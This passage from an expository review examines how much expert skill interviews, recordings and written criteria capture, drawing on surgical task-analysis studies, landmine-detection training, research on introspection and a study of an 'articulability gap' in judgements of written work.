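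Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons who were operating and explaining at the same time. Each performed a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, while a junior trainee watched. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer later reviewed the films and questioned each surgeon, and the researchers turned the answers into a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions. (The main text gives 14 decisions, but the appendix lists 16 and the percentages fit 16.)

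Of the three surgeons, the most thorough mentioned 61% of the steps and 43% of the decisions. The other two mentioned about half of the steps, and 25% and 38% of the decisions. All three scored lower when the researchers counted a step only if the surgeon explained how to do it.

In a third study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe, without operating, how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury to the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids to hand, and one had a CTA interview. The surgeons who were not interviewed left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Those with instruments to hand described the steps more completely than those working from memory. The CTA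 interview produced a better account than either, but the researchers interviewed only one surgeon, who may simply have been good at explaining.

| Procedure | What the experts did | Actions left out | Decisions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cricothyrotomy | Taught it on film | 51% | 73% |
| Colonoscopy | Performed and explained it | 39% to 54% | 57% to 75% |
| Femoral shunt | Described it only | no figure | nearly 70% |

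Sullivan was an author of all three studies, so their agreement is weaker support than the same result from separate groups would be.

### Which omissions a film can repair

If a surgeon forgets to mention guiding the camera round a bend in the bowel, the film still shows it. But one decision on the colonoscopy list is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. The film shows only whether the camera moved forward or stopped, not how much force the surgeon used or how much more would have torn the bowel. A trainee or a machine can't learn that limit from the recording unless the surgeon mentions it.

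An expert's unaided explanation therefore leaves out about half of the actions and most of the decisions. The colonoscopy trainees saw a demonstration and heard an explanation together, but the surgeons still did not mention most of their decisions. An attentive viewer could infer some of these, since a change of instrument shows that the surgeon chose something. The researchers did not test how many decisions a viewer could infer this way.

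### Automation of skill

The researchers propose that surgeons leave out steps because their skills have become automatic, which also leaves experts with little to say about familiar tasks in think-aloud studies. A beginner works from facts and instructions that are easy to repeat to someone else, but years of practice turn these into a skill whose separate steps blend together. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that experts have "literally lost access" to the behaviour and decisions involved.

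This is too strong for the steps that surgeons recalled when asked. A surgeon who can name a step when asked about it still has access to that knowledge. Some of the missing knowledge was what Collins calls relational, meaning that the expert had not thought to mention it. Automation could explain why a step did not come to mind, but not why a simple question was enough for the surgeon to recall it.

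Cricothyrotomy is also an odd example of automation because even expert surgeons do not perform it very often, as Campbell and colleagues note. Trauma surgeons routinely make cuts and insert tubes, but they rarely decide to open a patient's throat. If practice were the whole explanation, we would expect the experts to have left out more of the actions than of the decisions, but they left out more of the decisions.

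Some omissions have more ordinary explanations. The colonoscopy list begins with getting the patient's consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon may not think to mention once the examination is under way. It also includes recognising problems at particular bends in the bowel, which may not occur in an easy case. Sullivan and colleagues accept that a harder case might have led the experts to recall more.

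Surgeons may also not remember the cases that would best show their judgement. Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017) interviewed four transplant surgeons for *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*. The surgeons sometimes struggled to give examples, and explained that cases in which their expertise had prevented a complication "didn't register in their memory". When a surgeon avoids a complication and then forgets the case, neither a recording nor an interview shows the danger.

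### Merging several experts' accounts

Researchers interview several experts because each one leaves out some steps. A second or third interview adds more if the experts leave out different steps. If their omissions were unrelated, three experts who each supplied 66% of the steps would together miss only about 4% (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). But if practice makes the same steps automatic for everyone, the experts would all miss much the same ones, and further interviews would add little.

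Campbell and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons separately to prepare a trial of a training course in cricothyrotomy. They asked about the equipment, the steps, the reasons for and against operating, and when to choose each alternative. Each surgeon corrected the write-up of their own interview. The researchers then combined the six write-ups into one document and sent it to all the surgeons for further corrections.

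Merging surgeons' accounts can restore a step that one forgot and another remembered, but not a step that all of them forgot. This affects the omission rates because the researchers measured them against lists based on the same kind of interviews. If the lists are missing steps, the experts left out more than the rates suggest, but if the lists include steps that a good surgeon can skip, the rates are too high. Sullivan and colleagues found no accepted standard for colonoscopy to check their list against. They relied on three surgeons from their own institution and a single analyst, so they could not tell whether someone else would have produced the same list.

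The samples are small partly because the work is slow. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analysing one procedure. But larger studies are possible. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted CTA interviews for 102 anaesthetists who worked through four simulated emergencies. Simulation also lets researchers put every expert in the same rare danger, which they could not do with patients.

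### What could go wrong in a heart operation

Dias, Zenati and colleagues used CTA in *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery* to ask about problems as well as decisions. They filmed one coronary bypass operation from the patient's arrival to departure. In a coronary bypass, the surgeon uses a vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. A machine did the work of the heart and lungs for part of the operation they filmed.

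The researchers cut the film into 14 clips, one for each stage. They showed the clips separately to three surgeons, three anaesthetists and three perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine. After each clip, the interviewer asked which decisions and communications mattered, what problems might occur, and how the expert prevented or solved them. The answers yielded 137 items: 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies.

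A recording of a successful operation may contain the precautions but not the pitfalls they guard against. Dias and colleagues list both by stage, and several can be matched:

| Precaution a film could show | Pitfall it guards against |
|---|---|
| Someone runs salt water through the suction lines. | The team has connected the lines so that they flow backwards. |
| Someone writes the target for a blood-clotting test on a whiteboard. | The team starts inserting the tubes for the heart-lung machine before the anti-clotting drug has taken full effect. |
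| Two people check the tubes before use. | There is air in the lines. |
| The ventilator stays on until the perfusionist announces "full flow". | Someone turns the ventilator off too early. |

An imitation learning system might copy the salt-water test because it appears in every film. But if the lines were always connected correctly, the test would never change what happened next. Engineers who later trained the system to work faster could easily teach it to skip the test, and nothing in the films would show why it should be kept.

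Some of the decision points also arise only after something has gone wrong. For example, the anaesthetist may puncture an artery while placing a line in a large vein, and the team must then decide whether to cancel the operation. An archive of many operations would include some such events. Dias and colleagues cite studies in which 12% of heart-surgery patients had an adverse event in hospital.

The count of 43 pitfalls does not show how common or serious they are. Experts asked "What problems may occur during this step?" may repeat dangers they have only read about, and the researchers kept every answer, even if only one person gave it. This is reasonable for a list of dangers, because leaving out a real one could do more harm than including a doubtful one. All nine experts mentioned the decision about when to take the patient off the heart-lung machine.

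The team members also found different stages difficult. Surgeons reported their highest mental workload while joining the vessels, a stage when anaesthetists and perfusionists reported a low to moderate workload. Anaesthetists reported a high workload while putting the patient to sleep, when the other two groups reported a low one. A demonstration by one expert would therefore miss much of the knowledge that keeps the patient safe. The study has a similar gap, because the researchers did not interview any nurses.

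### When surgeons slow down

A surgeon's behaviour sometimes shows judgement that is otherwise hidden. For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton and Regehr (2010) interviewed 28 surgeons and spent 147 hours observing five liver, pancreas and bile-duct surgeons during 29 operations. They looked for moments when a surgeon moved from routine, largely automatic work to deliberate effort.

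In the most obvious cases, the surgeon stopped operating. In others, the surgeon had the music turned off or dropped out of a conversation. The subtlest form was "fine-tuning", in which the surgeon dealt with a minor problem while continuing to operate. Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) points out that the surgeon's hands may not slow down noticeably in any of these, because the change is in the surgeon's attention.

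The journalist Clark (2010) quotes several scenes from the study in *4 Signs of Surgeons' Inattention in the OR*. In one, a trainee was cutting through a liver when the surgeon noticed unusual anatomy and put a hand in the way to stop the trainee. The surgeon then looked up at the ceiling with closed eyes, and later joked about reading "the textbook on the ceiling". A film would show when the surgeon became concerned, but not what the surgeon was working out. In another scene, the surgeon noticed some bleeding and fell silent, while the trainee went on talking and two others in the room kept nodding to the music.

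Moulton and Regehr (2010), in *'Slowing down When You Should'*, found that surgeons planned to slow down at certain steps, such as tying the vessels at the top of the thyroid gland, or because a scan had shown something abnormal. At other times they slowed down in response to a surprise, such as a tumour stuck to the tissue around it. A machine that compared many films might learn that surgeons take extra care with the thyroid vessels, but it could not connect a pause with an abnormal scan unless the record included the scan. An interviewer could still use the pauses to choose which moments to ask about.

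A surgeon who fails to slow down, which Moulton and Regehr call "drifting", may give no sign of it. In one operation, the surgeon had carefully separated an artery that lay in an unusual position. Half an hour later, while chatting with the trainee, the surgeon forgot about the artery and tied it off with the bile duct. Until that moment, a film would have shown what looked like competent routine work, and a system trained to copy it would have had no basis for treating the surgeon's inattention as a fault.

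Many of the surgeons firmly denied that they ever worked automatically. According to Patient Safety Solutions, they felt they always monitored the situation to some extent. Moulton and Regehr accept part of this, arguing that automatic work can be attentive, as in fine-tuning, or inattentive, as in drifting. The researchers chose surgeons known for good judgement, so other surgeons may slow down less often or at different moments.

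St-Martin (2014), in *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments*, looked for moments that an observer in the operating theatre might miss. Ten experts, who had each done more than 250 keyhole gallbladder removals, thought aloud while watching edited films of six such operations. Their comments revealed judgements that might never show in behaviour, such as noticing a critical structure and deliberately keeping away from it.

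St-Martin had hoped that the experts would become concerned at the same moments, so that those moments could be used to teach and test trainees. They agreed on some, but their concerns varied considerably. Part of the variation may have come from watching somebody else operate, since each expert might have done the operation differently. But St-Martin also said there may be no "gold standard" of surgical judgement. In that case, a surgeon who does not mention a danger that is on a reference list may have forgotten it, or may disagree that it is dangerous.

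## Landmine detection: expert technique recovered from observation

Whoever buries practice landmines knows where they are and can count how many a searcher finds. This leaves less room for argument than in surgery, where surgeons can reasonably disagree about which moments in an operation were dangerous. Researchers could therefore work out why a few veterans found mines that trained soldiers missed. Much of the answer was in how the veterans moved the detector, which a camera could record.

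The US Army's hand-held detector of the 1990s, the AN/PSS-12, sends a magnetic field into the ground and sounds when it senses metal. Staszewski (2002), in *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill*, cites a 1991 Army test, just before the detector entered service. Soldiers found nearly all the mines that contained plenty of metal, but only 3% of the dummy M14s, which imitated a small plastic mine with very little metal.

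Veterans using the same detector found more than 90% of mines, including low-metal ones. The detector could therefore sense these mines, and the problem was largely how soldiers used it.

### Filming two experts

The Army asked Staszewski, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, to find out what was wrong with its training. Minkel's *Swept Up in Land Mines* describes how Staszewski filmed Floyd Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who worked with a humanitarian mine-clearing group, and one of Rockwell's protégés as they searched for dud mines. Staszewski recorded the position of the detector head, its clicks, and what the men said as they thought aloud. Thinking aloud is easier here than at a fire, because the search is slow and the mines cannot explode.

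*Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill* (Staszewski, 1999) presents a first model of the skill, based on these observations. Another round of filming, analysed second by second, confirmed and refined the model.

The experts floated the detector head over the ground in overlapping passes at about one foot per second, although the Army recommended three. When the detector clicked, they moved the head around the spot to find where the signal started and stopped. They pictured the outline these points made and judged by it as well as by the sound. Staszewski called this "prospecting for familiar spatial patterns".

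Jayatilaka, Sengeh and colleagues explain in *PETALS* that an outline can indicate the type of mine. In their example, an anti-personnel mine produces a small, round outline and an anti-vehicle mine produces a larger, roughly box-shaped one. When mines lie close together, their outlines overlap, and a searcher who cannot separate them may miss a mine or misjudge its location.

| Stage | What a recording contains | What Staszewski had to infer |
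|---|---|---|
| Search | The head moves slowly in overlapping passes. | Nothing that a trainee needs in order to copy it. |
| Investigation | The head circles a spot while the signal starts and stops. | The expert treats each start or stop as a point on an outline and holds the outline in mind. |
| Decision | The expert declares a mine or moves on. | The expert compares the outline with those of mines found before. |

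The inferences in the right-hand column are less certain than the measurements because they rest on what two men said. One was the other's protégé, so the two men may have shared habits that other experts lack.

However, the experts built their mental picture from where the detector's head was and whether the detector was sounding, and the recording captured both. Once researchers knew that the experts were tracing outlines, they could draw the outlines themselves. Jayatilaka and colleagues describe an earlier system that plotted the edge points on a screen. Novices judged accurately from these plots whether an object was a threat, even when somebody else had collected the points.

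Even the visible part of the technique is hard to judge without instruments. *Optimization of Army-Navy/Portable Special Search (AN/PSS)-14 Operator Training* (Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues, 2006) is a study of the course for a newer detector, which combines a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar. Trainees must keep the detector's head level and no more than two inches above the ground, and move it in straight lines at between 1.0 and 3.6 feet per second. Schweitzer and colleagues considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a trainer to judge a novice's movements accurately by eye. The course therefore includes the Sweep Monitoring System, which tracks the detector's head with cameras and displays its speed, its height and the ground it has covered.

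The speed limit for the new detector is above three feet per second, a speed the experts avoided with the old one. A film of Rockwell shows a slow sweep, but it doesn't show that the right speed depends on the detector. A robot that copied Rockwell's speed might search more slowly than necessary with the newer detector, or miss mines with one that needed an even slower sweep.

### The training trial

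If the experts succeeded because of technique rather than unusual talent, other soldiers should be able to learn that technique. Staszewski and Alan Davison, an Army researcher, tested this in 1999 with 20 combat engineers who had just completed the Army's standard training. They made some of the practice targets by putting small metal parts inside hockey pucks to imitate low-metal mines.

Before the new training, the soldiers found 57% of the targets. They found 91% of the high-metal anti-tank targets and 74% of the high-metal anti-personnel targets, but only 40% of the low-metal targets and 16% of the simulated M14s. One group then received 12 to 15 hours of instruction, drill and practice in the experts' technique, with immediate feedback. Afterwards, this group found 94% of the targets.

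Staszewski reports the control group's results as ratios. The trained group's detection rate was three times as high overall and more than six times as high for simulated M14s. The overall ratio is hard to reconcile with the earlier scores. A third of the trained group's 94% is about 31%, so the control group's detection rate would have had to fall by almost half between the two tests. The M14 ratio is more plausible. Even if the trained group found every M14, the control group found less than 17%, which is about what the soldiers had managed before.

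The trained soldiers did equally well in body armour. Eight of them then searched for real mines with disabled firing mechanisms. The mines were buried under a gravel road, where the soldiers could not easily see which ground they had already covered. They found 97% of the mines, including every M14, and each soldier found at least 90%. Only these eight were available for the test, so the figure may not represent the whole group.

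A searcher could get a perfect detection rate by declaring a mine at every click. The researchers had a tool for counting false alarms, but Staszewski gives no false-alarm rates for the trial. The soldiers missed fewer mines, but the results don't show how much time they would have lost digging up scrap.

In 2002 the heads of the Army's engineer school approved replacing the old course with the new one. By then, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon had begun field-testing a robot that used the experts' search technique. Staszewski does not report how well the robot performed, but engineers had evidently specified the movements precisely enough to program them.

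### Expert technique or practice with feedback

Staszewski, in *Cognitive Models of Human Expertise and their Scientific and Practical Value*, calls the models of the experts "blueprints" for the training. But besides being taught the experts' technique, the trained soldiers practised for many hours and learned at once whether they had found each target. Staszewski mentions no matching practice for the control group. To separate the effect of the technique from the effects of practice and feedback, the researchers would have needed a third group that practised the Army's old technique for the same number of hours with the same feedback.

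Two shorter courses offer some evidence, though neither was a controlled experiment. In one, 11 non-commissioned officers (NCOs) trained for three to four hours in August 2001. They improved less than the soldiers in the trial, particularly at finding the mines with the least metal. Staszewski suspected that the shorter practice was the main reason, but it also rained heavily, and moisture impairs the detector.

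Two weeks later, Army instructors gave other soldiers a 20- to 30-minute class and a few minutes of practice. Detection of M14s rose from 17% (65 of 375) to 75% (235 of 310). Detection of two other low-metal mines rose from 35% to 87% and from 29% to 85%. The officer in charge wrote that there had been no time to cover pattern recognition in much detail, and that the camera system for giving feedback had never worked properly.

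This result suggests that the visible part of the technique could produce a large improvement on its own, with little practice. However, the study had no control group, and the soldiers repeated the same lanes in the later test, so some may have remembered where the mines were.

There is better evidence that feedback matters for the mental part of the skill. Jayatilaka and colleagues gave 59 civilians a basic mine detection course. For half of them, the instructors could see a display of the trainee's detector movements and the edge points the trainee had marked, and could point out exactly where the reasoning had gone wrong. In the final exam, which everybody took without the display, these trainees made errors on 6% of the tasks with clustered mines, compared with 21% for the others. Both groups learned the experts' technique, so the experts' knowledge alone cannot explain the difference.

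An earlier version of the system put the display on the detector, where trainees could watch it while searching. They treated it as one more thing to attend to. The edge points became helpful once instructors could use them to correct trainees right after the exercise.

A meta-analysis pooled studies from several fields that compared training based on cognitive task analysis (CTA) with training whose content was chosen in other ways. The average effect was large, with a Hedges's *g* of 0.871, which means that the CTA groups' average scores were about 0.87 standard deviations higher, after a correction for small samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee on a CTA-based course did better than about 81% of the comparison group.

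The pooled result makes it more likely that the experts' technique contributed to the soldiers' improvement. But there were fairly few studies, and the effects varied considerably with the CTA method and the training setting. An average across such different courses cannot show how much of the mine trial's result came from the technique. The soldiers also started with a very low score on M14s, so they had unusually large room to improve.

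### Which part of the skill faded

Soldiers lost some of this skill when they did not practise. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an assessment in Afghanistan in which soldiers who had not used the newer detector for a month or more found only 73.6% of the test mines. Refresher training raised this to 98.6%. Supervising NCOs who had not learned the technique could not see what the soldiers were doing wrong.

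In *Decay in AN/PSS-14 Operator Skill at 30, 60, & 90 Days*, Hancock (2006) looked for the parts of the skill that faded. The trainees, young men recruited mainly from schools, colleges and the National Guard, took a test at the end of a week-long course. Separate groups returned one, two or three months later.

| Days without practice | Simulated mines found at the end of training | Simulated mines found on return |
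|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| 60 | 97.7% | 83.6% |
| 90 | 90.5% | 83.3% |

The overall decline was statistically clear, but the differences in decline between the three groups were not. The trainees had 30 minutes of refresher training before the second test, which used the same lane as the first, so they may have forgotten more than these figures show.

Each lane contained nine simulated mines. The average number a trainee missed altogether rose only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.29, but the average number detected and then marked too far from the mine's centre rose from 0.29 to 1.06. Hancock found no evidence that the sweep had deteriorated. The trainees had become worse at using the pattern of signals to locate a mine exactly.

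The trainees had never learned to recognise harmless metal reliably. At the end of the course, the typical trainee found 96% of the buried scrap but identified only about 21% of it as scrap, and called the rest mines. An expert from the detector's manufacturer searched two lanes, found all 18 simulated mines and correctly dismissed 59 of 60 pieces of scrap. This was only one expert, but the result suggests that an operator who knew how to use the detector could tell most of the scrap from mines.

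Treating every piece of metal as a mine is safe for the searcher but creates extra work. According to Jayatilaka and colleagues, deminers with one group in Cambodia remove about a hundred pieces of harmless metal for every mine. Minkel reports that Staszewski later used a more precise camera system to look for the small differences that let experts tell mines from debris. Some skill that looks purely mental may therefore be visible in how experts move the detector.

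### When observation is enough

The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that people may learn less from watching an expert when the reasons for the expert's actions are hidden. This was less of an obstacle to learning how to sweep a mine detector, because a slow, low sweep finds more mines whether or not the searcher understands why.

The mine detector also turned the main sign of danger into a sound. Unlike the feel of a spongy roof, that sound could be recorded by a microphone as easily as the expert could hear it.

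Researchers could also bury as many disarmed mines as they liked and let people miss them. They could repeat situations that would be rare or deadly in the field, and compare successful searches with failures. They could also compare the experts with soldiers using the Army's standard technique, who swept faster and found less. Without that comparison, the experts' slow pace might have looked like a personal habit.

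On a live minefield, nobody has a map of the mines. If a searcher passes over one and the detector stays silent, the recording looks the same as one made over safe ground. A machine trained on it would learn to treat that sweep as a good one.

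## How accurate experts are about their own judgement

Staszewski could compare what the mine searchers said with the recorded path of the detector and the known positions of the mines. Interviewers can rarely check an expert's account so closely. When a fire captain says that a burning room was too quiet, nobody can repeat the fire with more noise to see whether he would still have ordered his crew out. He may be remembering what alarmed him or giving a reason he worked out afterwards.

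### Plausible reasons

With less serious decisions, psychologists can change one detail and see whether people choose differently. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used such experiments to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked.

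Some of them may have been afraid of looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, gives a better idea of where people's reasons come from. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. The researchers calculated each detail's real effect by comparing the ratings from files with and without it. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their opinion of someone.

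The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the real effects and the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the observers were right about intelligence, and the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers, like the observers, had judged which details were plausible causes. They proposed that a report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Critics later reanalysed this experiment and found evidence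 that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to describe their judgements accurately when they had been trained in explicit rules, as car mechanics are. But an expert who recites those rules adds nothing to the textbook, and a critical decision method (CDM) interview is meant to find what the textbook leaves out. Researchers could apply Nisbett and Wilson's test by asking nurses who had never seen a particular infant to guess which signs had worried the infant's own nurse. If they identified the signs as well as that nurse did, the interview might have recorded only what nurses generally believe.

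Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would overlook causes that consist of something not happening, such as smoke failing to turn white when water reaches a fire. The officer at the plastics factory did report that cue, but the interviews may be missing others like it. Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time. Their own subjects usually answered within minutes, whereas a CDM interview may take place months after the incident.

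### Which reports to trust

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that many of these experiments had asked questions that people could not answer from memory. In their model, people can report what they paid attention to, either while it is still in short-term memory or later, if they can retrieve it. If they never paid attention to a step, they cannot report it and have to infer an answer when asked about it.

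Ericsson and Simon found three faults in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Some questions supplied so much background that people could answer without consulting their memories. Others asked for something that had never been in memory, such as why a person had behaved differently from people in another group. Many were asked too late, when the relevant thoughts had probably left short-term memory.

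Both sides cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did mention it. Those who did not mention it said the answer came to them all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thoughts to remember.

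Another of Maier's results is harder to explain as forgetting. He showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not.

Reports made during a task have been more accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated their rule before placing each card. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards by a stated rule is a deliberate task, unlike sensing that a floor is about to give way.

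The model predicts that experts' accounts of skilled work will mainly suffer from omissions. Ericsson and Simon compare practice to compiling a computer program, which makes the program run much faster but hides its intermediate steps. They argue that these gaps do not invalidate the rest of the account.

People who cannot explain a judgement may give a wrong explanation when pressed for one. In one study, a boy playing a wheel of fortune learned to tell from patterns whether he would win, but he said he did not know how the winning and losing patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that did not fit the patterns.

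Ericsson and Simon prefer questions about particular events. Their example is Flanagan's critical incident technique, the forerunner of the CDM, in which pilots recalled an occasion when they had felt disoriented and described what they had seen, heard or felt. The CDM's questions about cues also ask about particular events, but its "what if" questions ask about events that never happened. Questions about rejected options can also prompt answers that are not memories. The officer who sent a crew through the front of a house had not considered going round the back, so his explanation that water from there would have spread the fire could not have been a memory of his reasoning.

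An officer's explanation of his decision may be correct even if he thought of it only during the interview. Other officers or a test fire could confirm whether water from the back spreads a fire, regardless of what he was thinking at the time. For someone who wants to avoid the danger, a true reason that he thought of later is more useful than a false one that guided him. Mistakes about which cues an expert used are more serious. If a captain relied on the sound of a fire but credits the heat, a machine built from his account will measure temperature but not sound.

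Klein and colleagues knew of Nisbett and Wilson's criticism when they interviewed the fire officers, and accepted that introspection gives only indirect evidence of how people think. They had each officer go over the events from different points in time, partly because this technique had helped eyewitnesses give accurate testimony. The technique may help an officer remember the fire, but it cannot show which of the things he noticed caused his decision.

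### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts can be wrong about their reasons and still be right that something is dangerous. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to establish when experts' intuitions deserve trust. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had led the study of fire commanders and Kahneman was known for research on errors in intuitive judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

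The two psychologists agreed on two main conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the work must have identifiable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the expert must have had a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a mistaken intuition can feel just like a correct one.

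By these standards, Kahneman and Klein consider medicine and firefighting fairly regular, unlike share prices or long-term politics. Feedback can also mislead experts. They describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

Many rare dangers have reliable warning signs, but experts don't get enough chances to learn them. The smoke before a backdraft is a real warning, but few firefighters see it even once. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding of the structural supports has unexpected damage. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. An expert may therefore be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, and it is difficult for the expert or anyone else to tell where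 the skill ends.

Caution reduces feedback further. If a commander withdraws a crew and the floor holds, the commander cannot tell whether the order was unnecessary or the floor would have collapsed under the crew's weight. A collapse after the crew has left is much better feedback, but a commander may never see one.

Experts can make up for some of this missing experience. Kahneman and Klein suggest that commanders have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought, through years of thinking and talking about them. Genuine experts can also recognise when a situation fits no familiar pattern, even if they do not know what to do about it. At the oil pumping station, the crews stopped and planned because they were unfamiliar with such a fire.

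Kahneman and Klein also recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down why. This can identify dangers that nobody on the team has experienced, but the answers are informed guesses that the team still has to check.

### Measuring what written criteria miss

The psychologists' experiments show that explanations can be wrong or incomplete, but not how much of a skilled judgement people can put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated this for judgements of written work. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields. These were real decisions, such as editors choosing stories for a homepage, reviewers accepting papers and readers voting for jokes. The researchers turned them into 42 prediction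 tasks and built three models for each:

- The first used only programs that check a text mechanically, for example by testing whether a change to some software fixes a failed test.
- The second used programs and written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a mathematical answer. A language model scored each text against the criteria.
- The third learned directly from the texts and people's choices. It could also use the scores from the programs and criteria.

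The researchers measured how often each model ranked a text people had chosen above one they had not. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The articulability gap is the third model's score minus the second's. It represents what a model can learn from the choices but not from the written criteria.

On one task, the models predicted which short stories would be popular with readers on the website Reddit. The second model scored 0.665 and the third 0.792, so the gap was 0.127. To find the share that the criteria captured, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from each score and divided:

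(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The other 43% of what the third model could predict was missing from the second. The table shows the results by field.

| Field | Share captured by programs and written criteria | Results on particular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | at least 85% | 8% to 28% missing, depending on the task |
| Mathematics | at least 85% | 8% to 26% missing, depending on the task |
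| Law and policy | at least 85% | no range given |
| Journalism | at least 85% | no range given |
| Humour | about 85% | figure for votes on jokes |
| Creative writing | 61% to 66% | 57% for readers' votes, no gap for best-of lists |
| Academic papers | 61% to 66% | 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance, 58% for citations |

Programs alone did much worse on some tasks, capturing as little as 13%. In mathematics, correctness checks hardly predicted which answers people accepted, scoring at most 0.55, while written criteria about the argument scored about 0.65.

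The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues consider this consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

A large gap could simply mean that the researchers had missed some good criteria. To estimate how much they had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. They searched for criteria in rounds and noted how many proposals in the last round were new:

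value of the missing criteria ≤ *G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

Here *G* is the improvement in the score from the last round, and *μ* is the fraction of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added 0.004 to the score and a fifth of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would add at most 0.001. On the story task, the score rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668. The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, so the estimate could be wrong if every search missed an important criterion.

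The third model may also have learned clues that have nothing to do with quality, such as a story's posting time. Its score on the story task fell from 0.79 towards 0.73 as the researchers corrected for more of these clues. A drop to 0.73 would roughly halve the gap.

Two people also compared texts from both ends of the range to see what the criteria had missed. In the texts with large gaps, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further, much like the fire officers who called roofs "spongy".

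### What is lost by following the criteria

Spangher and colleagues next looked at cases where the second and third models picked different texts from the same group. People's actual choices matched the third model's pick more often, by 4.4 to 1 for citations of academic papers and 1.4 to 1 for accepted answers in mathematics.

They then tested how the models select from new texts. For each prompt, they gathered 18 responses from language models, plus some written by people. The second and third models each ranked the whole pool, and the researchers checked where each model's top-ranked response fell in the other's ranking. On average, the top response from the model trained on choices was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top response was only at about the 60th percentile of the other ranking.

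Texts selected by the written criteria therefore fell further short on people's unwritten preferences than texts selected by learned preference fell short on the criteria. The researchers explain that good texts usually satisfy the criteria, so a model that learns from people's choices also learns much of what the criteria cover. The criteria model has no information about preferences that the criteria leave out. This favours behavioural data, because choices can reflect both stated and unstated standards, while a list contains only those that somebody managed to write down.

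The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The difference between the 70th and 60th percentiles is modest, and nobody asked people which of the new texts they preferred, so both models could have been wrong. The third model also had a built-in advantage because it could use the criterion scores. The researchers also did not train a language model on either set of rankings to see whether its writing got worse.

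Spangher and colleagues also do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, but the gap is the difference between two models' scores, and some of it may reflect poor data. Citations, for example, measure attention as well as quality. The criteria came from existing guidelines or language models, and no expert wrote any for the study. Careful interviews might have produced better criteria, and Spangher and colleagues suggest adapting methods such as the CDM to study what the criteria miss.

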